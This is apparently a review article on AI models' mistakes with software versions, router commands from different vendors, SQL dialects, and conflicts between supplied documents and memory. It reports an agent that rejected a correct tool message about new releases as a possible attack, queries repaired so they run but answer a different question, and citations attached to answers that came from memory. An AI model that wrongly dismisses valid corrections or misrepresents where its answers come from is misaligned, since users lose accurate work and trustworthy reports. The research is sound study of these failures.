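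Retrieval added little once the models had the list. The search used the question's wording, which describes what the program should do but seldom names the functions it needs. Wang and colleagues also suspect that a retrieved signature sometimes conflicted with what the model had learned from another release.

Even with the list, more than half the programs failed their tests, mostly for reasons unrelated to release numbers. GPT-5.4, which already had few installation problems, passed 49 percent of the tests with the original prompt and 47 percent with the list. Wang and colleagues classified 57 percent of its failures with the original prompt as wrong results and 35 percent as runtime errors.

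### Caution, forced numbers and old questions

Preferring older releases can be sensible, since new ones may have undiscovered bugs. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, saw two coding agents deliberately choose an old release of Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7. Caution could explain a lag of a year, but not invented releases, pins that conflict with each other, or releases with serious known flaws, which a cautious programmer would avoid.

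In PinTrace, models were asked for version numbers they might otherwise have left out, so 37 to 56 percent should not be treated as the rate in everyday programming. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined real changes that coding agents and people had proposed to 2,807 popular software projects. Of the releases that agents added or updated, 2.46 percent had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64 percent for people. The agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the gap is only suggestive. Both rates are far below PinTrace's, partly because Singla and colleagues counted single libraries, included those that have never had a recorded flaw, and ignored flaws discovered later.

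The two studies also differ on how easy the problem is to fix. Wang and colleagues found that for 95 percent of the vulnerable releases, every release with the same first number had some known flaw. Singla and colleagues found that 58 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices needed only an update that kept the same first number. The results probably differ because Singla and colleagues looked for a release that fixed the flaw in question, while Wang and colleagues required one with no known flaws.

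When models can decline to name a new release, newer ones do so more often than earlier ones. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* covers about 37,000 requests for upgrade advice, in which a model could recommend staying on the current release. Invented releases fell from about one in four recommendations in earlier models to one in 16 in the best newer one. Advice to change nothing rose from about 17 to 33 percent, so part of the improvement came from abstaining. Sonatype has an interest in finding that models need live data about libraries, because it sells that data, but its figures suggest that newer models invent fewer releases.

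The age of the questions may also be a cause. About three quarters date from 2020 to 2022, and old code in a question could prompt a model to name an old release. Wang and colleagues pooled the years in their main results, so PinTrace does not establish how much the questions' age matters. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by writing new one-line requests that mentioned no library and contained no code.

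### Agents that can look up the release

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as coding agents that could run commands and search. They counted a choice as stale if it excluded the newest release as of October 2026, whether or not the choice was vulnerable. Opus made a stale choice in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek in 39 percent.

Neither agent made a stale choice for a Python package. They usually added packages with a command that looks up the newest release, or wrote a minimum release instead of an exact one. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects, has no such command, and both agents made a stale choice there in all 30 runs. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1. Old questions cannot explain this result, which suggests that the weakness that PinTrace found persists in newer models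 when they rely on memory.

Sharma and colleagues also built a program, YUL, that checks each release before the agent can save it, blocks stale ones and names the newest. With YUL, Opus ended on the newest release in 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. The newest release can be the wrong choice, and one of Opus's three exceptions was a deliberate choice for compatibility.

Both of DeepSeek's exceptions occurred because it treated the correction as untrustworthy. The releases were newer than its training data, and in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs it identified YUL's message as a possible attack hidden in the tool's output. In one run it concluded that version 7 did not exist.

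## Routers and databases from different vendors

Products from different vendors often use the same names for the same functions, but their commands and defaults differ. A model's answer can therefore be right for one vendor's product and wrong for another's, just as it can be right for one release of a product and wrong for the next.

### One timer with two defaults

In a hypothetical example, an engineer asks an assistant for the default BGP hold time on a router that runs Junos, Juniper's operating system. The assistant replies, "The default BGP hold time is 180 seconds." That is the default on Cisco's IOS, but on Junos it is 90 seconds.

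Routers in separate networks use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Each router sends its neighbours regular keepalive messages, and a neighbour ends the session if it receives none within a period called the hold time. O'Reilly's *13-1. timers bgp keepalive holdtime*, from a handbook on Cisco's BGP commands, gives defaults of 60 seconds between messages and 180 seconds for the hold time.

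The wrong default hold time reads as well as the right one because both are plausible and both appear in real manuals. Even a single vendor can use both. Extreme Networks' *neighbor timers* gives a default of 90 seconds for one product line, and its *timers (BGP)* gives 180 seconds for another. LANCOM Systems' *timers bgp* describes a command with the same form as Cisco's, `timers bgp keepalive holdtime`, but LANCOM's default hold time is 90 seconds. A forum post that quotes the command without naming the product is therefore as ambiguous as a tutorial that gives a default without a release number.

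The error could also change how a network behaves. According to LANCOM's page, two neighbours use the smaller of their hold times, so a Junos router and a Cisco router with default settings would use 90 seconds. If the engineer believes the assistant and writes 180 into the Junos configuration, thinking it is the default, the session will use 180 seconds. If one router then stops responding, the other may keep sending traffic to it for 180 seconds instead of 90. Neither router reports an error, because 180 is a valid setting.

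### 1,427 commands at ShowNet

*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes how models handle real equipment from several vendors. From 31 May to 13 June 2025, 105 engineers used a chatbot while they built and ran ShowNet, a temporary network at a technology exhibition in Japan. ShowNet had about 700 devices, and its routers and switches came from eight vendors.

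The chatbot used GPT-4.1. It could search the network's design documents, its operation guide and the previous year's configuration files, read support tickets, and run commands on routers and switches. Its software could look up each device's operating system but had no list of valid commands, so the model had to supply those from memory. To display the IPv6 routing table, for example, the model needed `show route table inet6.0` on a Juniper router and `show route ipv6 unicast` on one running Cisco's IOS XR.

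The chatbot ran 1,427 commands on devices from Cisco, Juniper, Huawei and A10 Networks, and 213 of them (14.9 percent) failed because of syntax errors. Nakamura and Eguchi do not report how many of the 213 would have worked on another vendor's device, so the figure does not measure how often the chatbot confused vendors. They also expect different results on devices whose commands are missing from the training data.

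Counting syntax errors does not catch a valid command that does the wrong thing. One engineer asked for links that ran the routing protocol IS-IS but did not have a maximum packet size of 9,000 bytes. The chatbot ran a single command on each router to find them. The Cisco routers rejected their version as invalid, while the Juniper routers ran theirs but produced no clear output. The chatbot reported that its attempt had failed, but someone who saw only an empty result could have concluded that every link was set correctly.

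The count also leaves out configuration errors, because the researchers had blocked the chatbot from changing settings. It could still suggest configurations for engineers to enter themselves. When an engineer asked for basic configuration commands for a Cisco 8000 series router, the chatbot assumed that the router ran IOS XE and wrote commands for that system. The router runs IOS XR, which organises its commands differently. Knowing the vendor was not enough to choose the right commands, because Cisco makes both systems.

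The chatbot often wrote faulty configurations for devices whose documentation is not public. The model had probably learned little about these devices, but it still produced configurations for them.

### Six Cisco routers

A newer model did much better on a small test. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) gave three free chatbots the same short request and diagram of six Cisco routers. The routers formed two networks of three. Those within each network were to exchange routes through the OSPF protocol, and one border router in each was to exchange routes with the other network through BGP.

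Politis pasted each chatbot's commands into the routers and checked which addresses each router could reach. Each one had to learn routes to six address ranges it was not directly connected to.

| Chatbot | Routes on each border router | Routes on each inner router | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 20 of 36 |
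| Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 36 |

ChatGPT's configuration worked perfectly and was almost identical to the one Politis had written by hand. Gemini's border routers learned the other network's routes but did not pass them on to the inner routers, because Gemini had left out the commands for this step. Le Chat left out the commands for passing routes in either direction. It also gave the networks identifying numbers that differed from those in the diagram, although Politis did not count this against it.

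The errors Politis describes are missing routes, not commands the routers rejected. An engineer might not notice a missing route until traffic failed to arrive.

ChatGPT's result shows that a current model can write a complete working configuration from one request, but the test was very small. It used one network, one request and one answer from each chatbot, so a chatbot that succeeded only half the time would have an even chance of the same perfect score. Because every router was a Cisco, the test provides little evidence about confusion between vendors.

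The scores also don't reflect most numerical settings. Politis mentions that Cisco routers assign a default cost of 1 to routes they pass from BGP into OSPF. A configuration with a different cost, or with the wrong hold time, could still have scored 36 out of 36.

### Translating Cisco into Juniper

A model's errors about the differences between vendors are easier to identify when it has to translate one vendor's configuration into another's. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to translate a Cisco configuration into a Juniper one. They used one program to find invalid lines and another to compare how the two configurations would behave.

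The paper lists eight kinds of error. Two are syntax errors, which the first program could find without knowing what the configuration was for. The other six, such as a missing routing policy or a different link cost, occur in valid configurations that do not match the original. GPT-4 could correct six of the eight kinds when given an automatically written description of the problem. The two it could not correct were both differences in behaviour.

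One of those errors involved a Cisco rule with the condition `ge 24`, which makes the rule match a block of addresses and the smaller blocks inside it. Juniper's lists of address blocks have no direct equivalent, and GPT-4 often left the condition out. The result was valid but matched different routes. When asked to correct it, GPT-4 sometimes wrote `1.2.3.0/24-32`, which is not valid in a Juniper list. This new error is easier to find than the original because a router would reject it.

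In another example, a link had a cost of 1 in the Cisco configuration and 0 in the translation. Different defaults could cause this mismatch, but Mondal and colleagues do not explain it.

Sometimes the same feature works differently on different vendors' devices. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes a feature that restricts traffic to links with certain labels. If an engineer lists several labels, Juniper accepts a link with any of them, while Cisco requires all of them. The default behaviour differs too. The paper proposes having the model write the configuration in a vendor-neutral format, which conventional software then converts for each device. The model would no longer need to remember each vendor's commands, but the converter would have to handle these differences correctly.

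No published study appears to have measured how often models give one vendor's default value for another vendor's product. *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation* (Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest. It tested how well five models turn descriptions of what a network should do into commands for three vendors' devices, repeating each test ten times. The choice of vendor affected the results more than the choice of task, and some failures on Huawei devices were not visible in the overall scores. This is good evidence that vendors matter, but it doesn't give an error rate for defaults such as the hold time.

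### The dialects of SQL

Researchers have measured more of these errors in databases. Most databases accept queries in SQL, a language for retrieving and changing data, but each vendor has its own dialect. Some differences cause an error message, and others change the result without one.

| What the query does | Where it works as intended | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the number of rows with `LIMIT` | MySQL, PostgreSQL | Oracle rejects it. |
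| Joins three pieces of text with `CONCAT` | MySQL | Oracle rejects it, because its version takes only two. |
| Rounds a floating-point number to two decimals with `ROUND` | MySQL | PostgreSQL rejects it until the query converts the number to another type. |
| Joins text with two vertical bars | PostgreSQL | MySQL runs it but treats the bars as "or". |
| Sorts rows that have missing values | Any database | The missing values come first in some databases and last in others. |

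In *Dial*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied knowledge overshadowing) built a test of 2,218 questions for six databases, keeping only questions whose SQL query fails on at least one of the six. They also gave the models the correct tables and columns, so that most errors would come from the SQL dialect.

They sort dialect errors into three types. A model may use a function that the database does not have, such as MySQL's `GROUP_CONCAT` in Oracle. It may use a real function incorrectly, for example by passing three arguments to Oracle's `CONCAT`. Or it may break a rule about how parts of a query fit together. For example, if a query removes duplicate rows, PostgreSQL requires it to sort only by columns it returns, but SQLite does not.

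Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to training on the most common dialects. Their results for ExeSQL, a model trained further on MySQL queries, support this explanation. About 84 percent of its queries ran on MySQL, but only 5.5 percent ran on Oracle. A dialect's popularity does not explain every result, though. When the general-purpose model Qwen-3-Max was used with an earlier prompting method called DIN-SQL, 67 percent of queries ran on Oracle and only 50 percent on MySQL, which Zhang and colleagues call one of the dominant dialects.

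### Fewer rejected queries, more silent errors

Zhang and colleagues also built Dial, a system that retrieves rules and functions from the vendors' documentation, runs each query, and repairs those that fail. The table compares Dial with DIN-SQL, using GPT-5.2 for both. "Ran, wrong result" is the published share of queries that ran minus the share that returned the expected result.

| Database and method | Rejected | Ran, wrong result | Ran, right result |
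|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, DIN-SQL | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| PostgreSQL, Dial | 3% | 48% | 49% |
| SQL Server, DIN-SQL | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| SQL Server, Dial | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Oracle, DIN-SQL | 37% | 23% | 39% |
| Oracle, Dial | 0% | 51% | 49% |

Dial gave more right answers than DIN-SQL on all three databases and almost eliminated rejected queries. But the share of all queries that ran and returned a wrong result more than doubled. About 40 percent of the DIN-SQL queries that ran were wrong, compared with about half of Dial's, so a user would have less reason to trust a Dial query just because it ran.

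Some of these wrong results have causes other than the dialect. Zhang and colleagues point out that some questions have more than one reasonable interpretation and that the grading accepts only one output format. These problems would affect any system, so the table is better evidence of the difference between queries that run and queries that return the right result than of the exact number of dialect errors.

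Retrieving the documentation was not enough to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested Dial on Qwen-3-Max without its repair step, with and without its collection of dialect rules. On Oracle, the rules raised the share of queries that ran from 91 to 98 percent but added less than one point of accuracy. On PostgreSQL and SQL Server, accuracy was two to three points lower with the rules. The full system, which includes the repair step, gained between 7 and 10 points on all three. Unlike retrieval alone, the repair step checks the query by running it and comparing it with the original plan.

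### Dividing by zero

The number of error messages also depends on how strict the database is. If a query divides by zero, PostgreSQL stops the query with an error, while MySQL returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, and continues.

Suppose a query divides sales by customers for each of three shops and then averages the results. Two shops have values of 10 and 20, and the third had no customers. MySQL evaluates the division by zero as NULL, skips it when averaging, and returns 15. PostgreSQL returns an error instead. The person may have wanted 15, but the number doesn't show that it covers only two of the three shops.

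Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-SQLFix*, ran the same model-written queries on two databases and recorded 68 errors in MySQL and 117 in PostgreSQL. Division problems accounted for 16 error reports in MySQL and 91 in PostgreSQL, and PostgreSQL produced another 70 about `ROUND`, while MySQL produced none. (One query can cause several reports.) Some of the difference comes from MySQL accepting operations that PostgreSQL refuses, so the lower count does not mean that the model knew MySQL better.

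Databases can give different results for division even when no zero is involved. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, point out that PostgreSQL discards the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, but keeps it if either number has a decimal part. PostgreSQL and MySQL both run a query containing 3/2, but PostgreSQL returns 1 and MySQL returns 1.5.

### When a repair hides the error

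An error message lets a model try again, which helped considerably in the tests of programming libraries. It can also lead the model to write a query that runs but answers a different question.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the average number of schools that opened per month in 1980. The model's query nested one calculation inside another in a way that SQL does not allow, and it used the function `MONTH`, which SQLite does not have. SQLite reported only the first fault. In trying to correct it, the model removed the average. The repaired query ran and returned a count for each month, which looks reasonable unless the reader remembers that the user asked for an average.

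Their results on 1,534 SQLite questions suggest that this is a common problem. With one way of generating queries, 306 failed to run. Showing the model the error messages reduced that to 72, so 234 more queries ran. But accuracy rose only from 45.9 to 51.3 percent, or about 83 more correct answers, so roughly two thirds of the repaired queries seem to have returned a wrong result. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

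Guo and colleagues' own system checks each proposed repair and rejects any that remove parts of the query unrelated to the fault. After its repairs, only 16 queries failed to run, but accuracy rose to just 52.9 percent. Guo and colleagues say the system cannot determine whether a valid query answers the question.

### Comparing the results

When a correct query already exists for another database, software can find silent errors in its translation by running both and comparing the results. Xie and colleagues did this with 143 queries and stored procedures (small programs that run inside a database), which models had translated from PostgreSQL into MySQL or Oracle. They also manually checked the translations whose results matched.

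| Model, without extra help | Right | Rejected | Ran, not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 102 | 14 | 27 |

About three in five of GPT-4o's errors and two in three of DeepSeek's were silent. When the models received error messages, descriptions of any differences in the results, and a summary of the dialect features in the query, GPT-4o's silent errors fell to 12 and DeepSeek's to 16.

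The models still made 44 errors between them, and not all involved confusing vendors. In 17 cases, the models had made unnecessary changes to parts of the query that had nothing to do with the dialect, such as dropping a column from a grouping. The translation became correct once the researchers removed those parts. Another 14 errors involved `ROLLUP`, which adds subtotals and works slightly differently in MySQL and PostgreSQL.

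Xie and colleagues built RISE, a system that has a language model translate a shortened query and turns the result into a rule for translating the full one. RISE translated all but two of the 143 queries correctly. One failure involved the operator `||`, which joins text in PostgreSQL but means "or" in MySQL. The automatic check treated the faulty translation as equivalent to the original query because both returned no rows on the test data.

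## When a supplied document contradicts what the model remembers

A model given a document may still answer from its parametric memory. Researchers can tell which source it used only when the two disagree, which is called a *knowledge conflict*. They therefore create conflicts on purpose and check whether the answer matches the document or the model's closed-book answer, the one it gives without the document.

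### A dose multiplied by ten

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered each question without a document, then with a page that contained the answer, and then with altered copies of that page. The researchers multiplied doses and other numbers by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They altered names at three levels, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

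One question is about the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin, a bladder drug. Suppose, for illustration, that the page gives 30 mg and the model also answers 30 without seeing the page. The altered copies then give 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 45, 60, 90, 150 and 300 mg. If the model is given the copy with 60 mg and answers 60, it has followed the document. If it answers 30, it has relied on its memory. Any other number matches neither.

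The further a document's value was from the true one, the less likely the models were to follow it, so a document that gave 36 mg would mislead them more often than one that gave 300 mg. They were also less likely to follow a document if they had been confident in the answer they gave without it. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens. For every 10 percentage points that this probability rose, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

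The size of a change may matter mainly because large changes look implausible. If so, even a large difference offers little protection against a value from another software release. For example, the default number of trees in a random forest has been both 10 and 100, and either looks reasonable.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wu and colleagues counted cases in which the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, as well as cases in which the document was false. They included both because a program could get full marks on a test with only false documents by ignoring them all, or on a test with only true documents by copying them all.

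| Model | Followed a wrong document when memory was right | Followed a right document when memory was wrong | Right answers, both kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% | 54% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% | 50% |

The last column weights both kinds of case equally, so either of the two simple programs would score 50 percent. Llama-3 scored no higher. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, and the difference between their scores comes almost entirely from how often they rejected false ones.

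Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. The software gets one answer with the document and one without, and keeps the one with the higher average token probability. The two sets of probabilities are on different scales, so a better version compares percentiles, ranking each answer's probability among answers given the same way, with or without a document. For GPT-4o, this raised the share of right answers from 62 to 75 percent. Out of 100 conflicts, half with a wrong document and half with a wrong memory, the model had followed the wrong document in 30 and kept the wrong memory in 2. With the correction, it followed the wrong document in about 11 and kept the wrong memory in about 9.

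Adding four related pages had a similar drawback. With the extra pages, GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 38 percent of cases, down from 58 percent in the matching single-page run, but Claude Opus followed the correct document in only 78 percent, down from 90.

### Real documents

Altered documents are artificial, and in practice people often supply a document because the model's memory is out of date. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave it an unaltered passage containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage he caught cholera.

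The models rarely repeated their wrong answers. On average over six sets of questions, Llama2-7B did so in 1.6 percent of cases and the larger Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2 percent. Both models switched to a different wrong answer much more often, in about 21 percent of cases.

When a model repeated its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. For example, a passage about the 2016 Super Bowl named Coldplay as the main performer and Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory and gave the same answer after reading the passage. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in 9 percent of all passages given to Llama2-7B, but in 60 percent of those where the model repeated it.

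Software documentation often mentions an outdated value alongside the current one. For example, if a model remembers scikit-learn's old default of 10 trees, the page that gives the new default also mentions the old one.

### What the question asks for

The right response to a conflict depends on the task. A summary of a page should give the page's own figures, even if they are wrong. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, gave three small models the same conflicts with different instructions. For example, a model that from memory attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact might be given a passage that attributed the grooves to the gravity of Mars.

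When Qwen2.5-7B was told to use only the supplied passage, it chose the right one of four options 79 percent of the time if the passage agreed with its memory and 63 percent if the passage contradicted it in a plausible way. When it was told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 83 percent with an agreeing passage and 66 percent with a contradicting one. Both the passage and the model's memory affected its answers, even when it was told to use only one of them.

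Sun and colleagues also report that conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy out a sentence. This is weak evidence, because exact-match scores on this task were below 2 percent even without a conflict, so they could hardly have fallen further.

Conflicts can distort grading too. In one example, GPT-4o graded an answer to the question of whether people can treat a toothache at home. The answer agreed with the reference answer, "Yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because it also repeated a passage's harmful advice, such as putting motor oil on the tooth. Automated checks of whether an answer is grounded could make the same mistake.

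Some newer models closely follow an instruction to use only their own knowledge, while others follow it only in part. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and supplied a one-sentence document stating a false answer to each. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. In the second column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, which covers 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

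| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 72% | 51% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five adopted its false answer essentially every time. The wording of a prompt can therefore almost entirely determine whether a model answers from the document or from memory, and someone who reads only the answer will not see that wording.

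The first column does not prove that the models abandoned correct memories. The best closed-book score, from GPT-5.5, was 62 percent, so the models often had no correct answer to abandon. Because every document was false, the test also cannot show whether a model that resisted false documents would have resisted true ones. *ClashEval* was designed to avoid this gap.

After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the document's false answer for 95 percent of obscure subjects, but for only 71 percent of well-known ones. How often editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whose questions included changing and disputed facts, reports instead that documents were least persuasive about changeable facts, and that changeability predicted the outcome better than popularity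 did. The two results may differ because facts about films seldom change. If the second result also holds for software defaults, documents would persuade models least where the models' memory is most likely to be out of date.

### Purple grass

A document's wording can also affect whether a model answers from it or from memory. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept each false claim fixed and varied only its stated authority. For example, one prompt read, "The grass is definitely purple," and another read, "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Both then asked for the colour of the grass, and the researchers compared the model's scores for twelve colours. Qwen2.5-7B chose the false colour in the prompt about 90 percent of the time after the confident wording and 14 percent after the rumour.

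They then looked for the cause inside the network. At each layer, the network represents the prompt up to that point as a long list of numbers called an activation. The experiment had three steps.

First, they found a direction for authority. They used prompts in which the claim was true, such as a confident statement and a rumour that the grass is green. Memory and document agree in these prompts, so the difference between the prompts cannot reflect a choice between memory and document. They subtracted the average activation for the rumours from the average for the confident statements, then scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction s.

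Second, they pushed activations along this direction in prompts with a false claim. Adding four times the original difference at one layer made Qwen follow the rumours 76 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. A push of the same size in a random direction had a much smaller effect. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but because the push was far larger than the natural difference, it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when nobody interferes.

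Third, they exchanged values that had occurred naturally. An activation h has a position along the direction, z = s · h. For each matched pair, they gave the rumour prompt the position from the confident prompt and left everything else unchanged:

h′(rumour) = h(rumour) + [z(confident) − z(rumour)] × s

They also made the reverse exchange, and repeated both at eight layers. If p is the share of prompts on which the model follows the document, the result is

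gap closure = [rise in p(rumour) + fall in p(confident)] / [p(confident) − p(rumour)]

The exchange closed 68 percent of the gap in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 percent in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanges along random directions closed almost none of it.

These percentages can make the effect look larger than it is, because the formula adds the effects of two exchanges. If the model had responded to each prompt exactly as it originally did to the other prompt in the pair, the gap would have reversed and the closure would have been 200 percent. With a gap of 76 points, a closure of 68 percent means that each exchange moved the rate by about 26 points on average, or a third of the gap. The direction therefore accounts for only part of the effect of authority. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for the other two models, where the strictest control directions had nearly the same effect.

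Other signs of authority, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus, worked in much the same way, but first-person confidence did not. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point.

### A gauge and a control

Researchers can read a quantity from a direction inside a network even when the model's choice does not depend on that direction. Changing the value along it would then not change the choice, just as moving the needle on a fuel gauge does not put petrol in the tank.

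Shih and colleagues found such a case with facts about countries and US states. A direction learned from one set distinguished confident statements from rumours in the other almost perfectly. Exchanging values along that direction at any single layer had almost no effect on the answers, whereas changing the stated authority shifted them by 45 to 49 percentage points. A single exchange is a weaker intervention than the eight used for colours, so exchanging values at several layers together might still have had an effect.

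A more direct test of transfer added questions about what objects are made of. On these, a direction learned from materials closed 57 percent of the gap in Qwen, while one learned from colours closed 9 percent. On colour questions, the colour direction closed 74 percent and the material direction closed 21 percent.

The positions transferred well between tasks. When the researchers kept the material direction but inserted positions measured on colour prompts, the exchange closed 68 percent of the gap. A high position meant high authority in both tasks, but the direction that worked best was different. The directions may differ because of how the researchers sampled the prompts, or because a single straight direction is too simple to describe what the tasks share.

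This makes it hard to build a general switch between document and memory. Another reason, according to the review of earlier work in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), is that some attention heads can change from using information from the document to using information from memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

### One false summary

A search agent, which looks for its own documents, also has to choose between sources that disagree. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 questions that an agent must answer by piecing together business records. For one question, the agent must find which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right supplier, but no document names it as the answer. The researchers then added one short trade article that names the wrong supplier.

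| Model | Right without the false summary | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

GPT-5.4 always found at least one of the true records, but it ran an average of 4.5 searches when the summary was present, down from 7.1 without it. Given all the records directly in its input, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the summary. It could usually resolve the conflict, but it tended to stop searching before it had the evidence.

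A document's stated authority also affected how often GPT-5.4 adopted its false answer. On questions the model had previously answered correctly, it did so 84 percent of the time when the document was a trade article and 54 percent when it was a hedged, anonymous forum post. An official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade article. A general instruction to verify evidence raised accuracy only from 12 to 28 percent. An instruction that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 percent, but writing it required knowing what kind of false document to expect.

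Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found the same weakness in agents that write long reports. One misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0 to 55 percent on average. The researchers used only documents that five models with search access had all classified as misleading. Three of those models also powered agents in the test, so models that could identify a misleading document when asked to check it did not reliably do so while writing a report.

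Agents sometimes answer from memory instead of from the documents they find. In *DeepStress* (2026), every relevant document the agents found was wrong, yet they still correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, a test based on Wikipedia. They could also answer many of these questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent first guesses an answer from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it. A log of searches is therefore weak evidence of where an answer came from, as is a citation to a document the model did not use.

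### Should a model follow the document?

One argument for having models follow the document is that a correct one improves their accuracy. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 47 percent of all questions correctly from memory and 94 percent with the correct page. For recent news, the figures were 9 and 97 percent. Someone who supplies a manual has usually chosen it because it covers the right release or device, which the model may confuse with others. If the manual is wrong, its owner can find the error and correct it for everyone, while errors in the model's weights are hard to find and correct. A model that overrides documents can also reject true information because it is new, as DeepSeek did when it treated a notice about current software releases as a possible attack.

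The argument against always following the document is that people want correct answers. Someone who asks for a maximum dose wants a safe number, even if the document contains a misprint, and a pharmacist who saw a tenfold overdose on a prescription would not simply fill it. Most pages that a search returns have not been vetted, and anyone can publish a false one. The model's memory could often expose such errors, so ignoring it wastes a safeguard. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) argues that existing methods lean towards either the document or memory, and that models need to adjust the balance case by case.

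Much of the disagreement comes down to how often the document is right when the two sources conflict. Call that share d. If a is the chance that the model keeps a wrong memory and b the chance that it follows a wrong document, then

error rate = a × d + b × (1 − d)

In the *ClashEval* results, ignoring answers that match neither source, GPT-4o keeps its remembered answer in about 4 percent of conflicts where the document is right, and follows the document in about 61 percent of conflicts where the document is wrong. With the percentile correction, these error rates become 17 and 21 percent. The correction therefore lowers the overall error rate only when the document is right in less than about 75 percent of conflicts. With a carefully maintained manual that is right in 95 percent of conflicts, it would raise the error rate from 7 to 17 percent. With web pages that are right in half of them,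 it would lower the error rate from 33 to 19 percent.

So a model should trust a reliable manual more than the open web, and applying one fixed rule to both would make its answers worse for at least one of them. These numbers come from one older model, but the trade-off applies to any model that cannot always tell which source is wrong.

Training data may affect how well a model weighs a supplied document against its memory. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) found that models learned to use both robustly only when their training documents repeated facts, were moderately inconsistent, and covered some facts far more than others. Developers usually regard all three as flaws, so cleaning the data too thoroughly could make models worse at handling conflicts.

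Sun and colleagues argue against treating the document and the model's memory as an either-or choice. An assistant could report that the page gives 60 mg, that it would have answered 30 mg without the page, and that the reader should check. The reader would then know where each number came from, but the model has to notice the conflict and act on it. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested models on facts that change over time. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on their own judgement of whether the fact could have changed.

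## Citations attached to answers that came from memory

An assistant that searches the web usually puts a link or a number after each claim, and most readers will assume that the claim came from that page. Such a citation can be tested separately for support (whether the source backs up the claim) and origin (whether the claim came from the source). A *post-rationalised citation* is one attached to an answer that did not come from the cited source, even if the source supports it.

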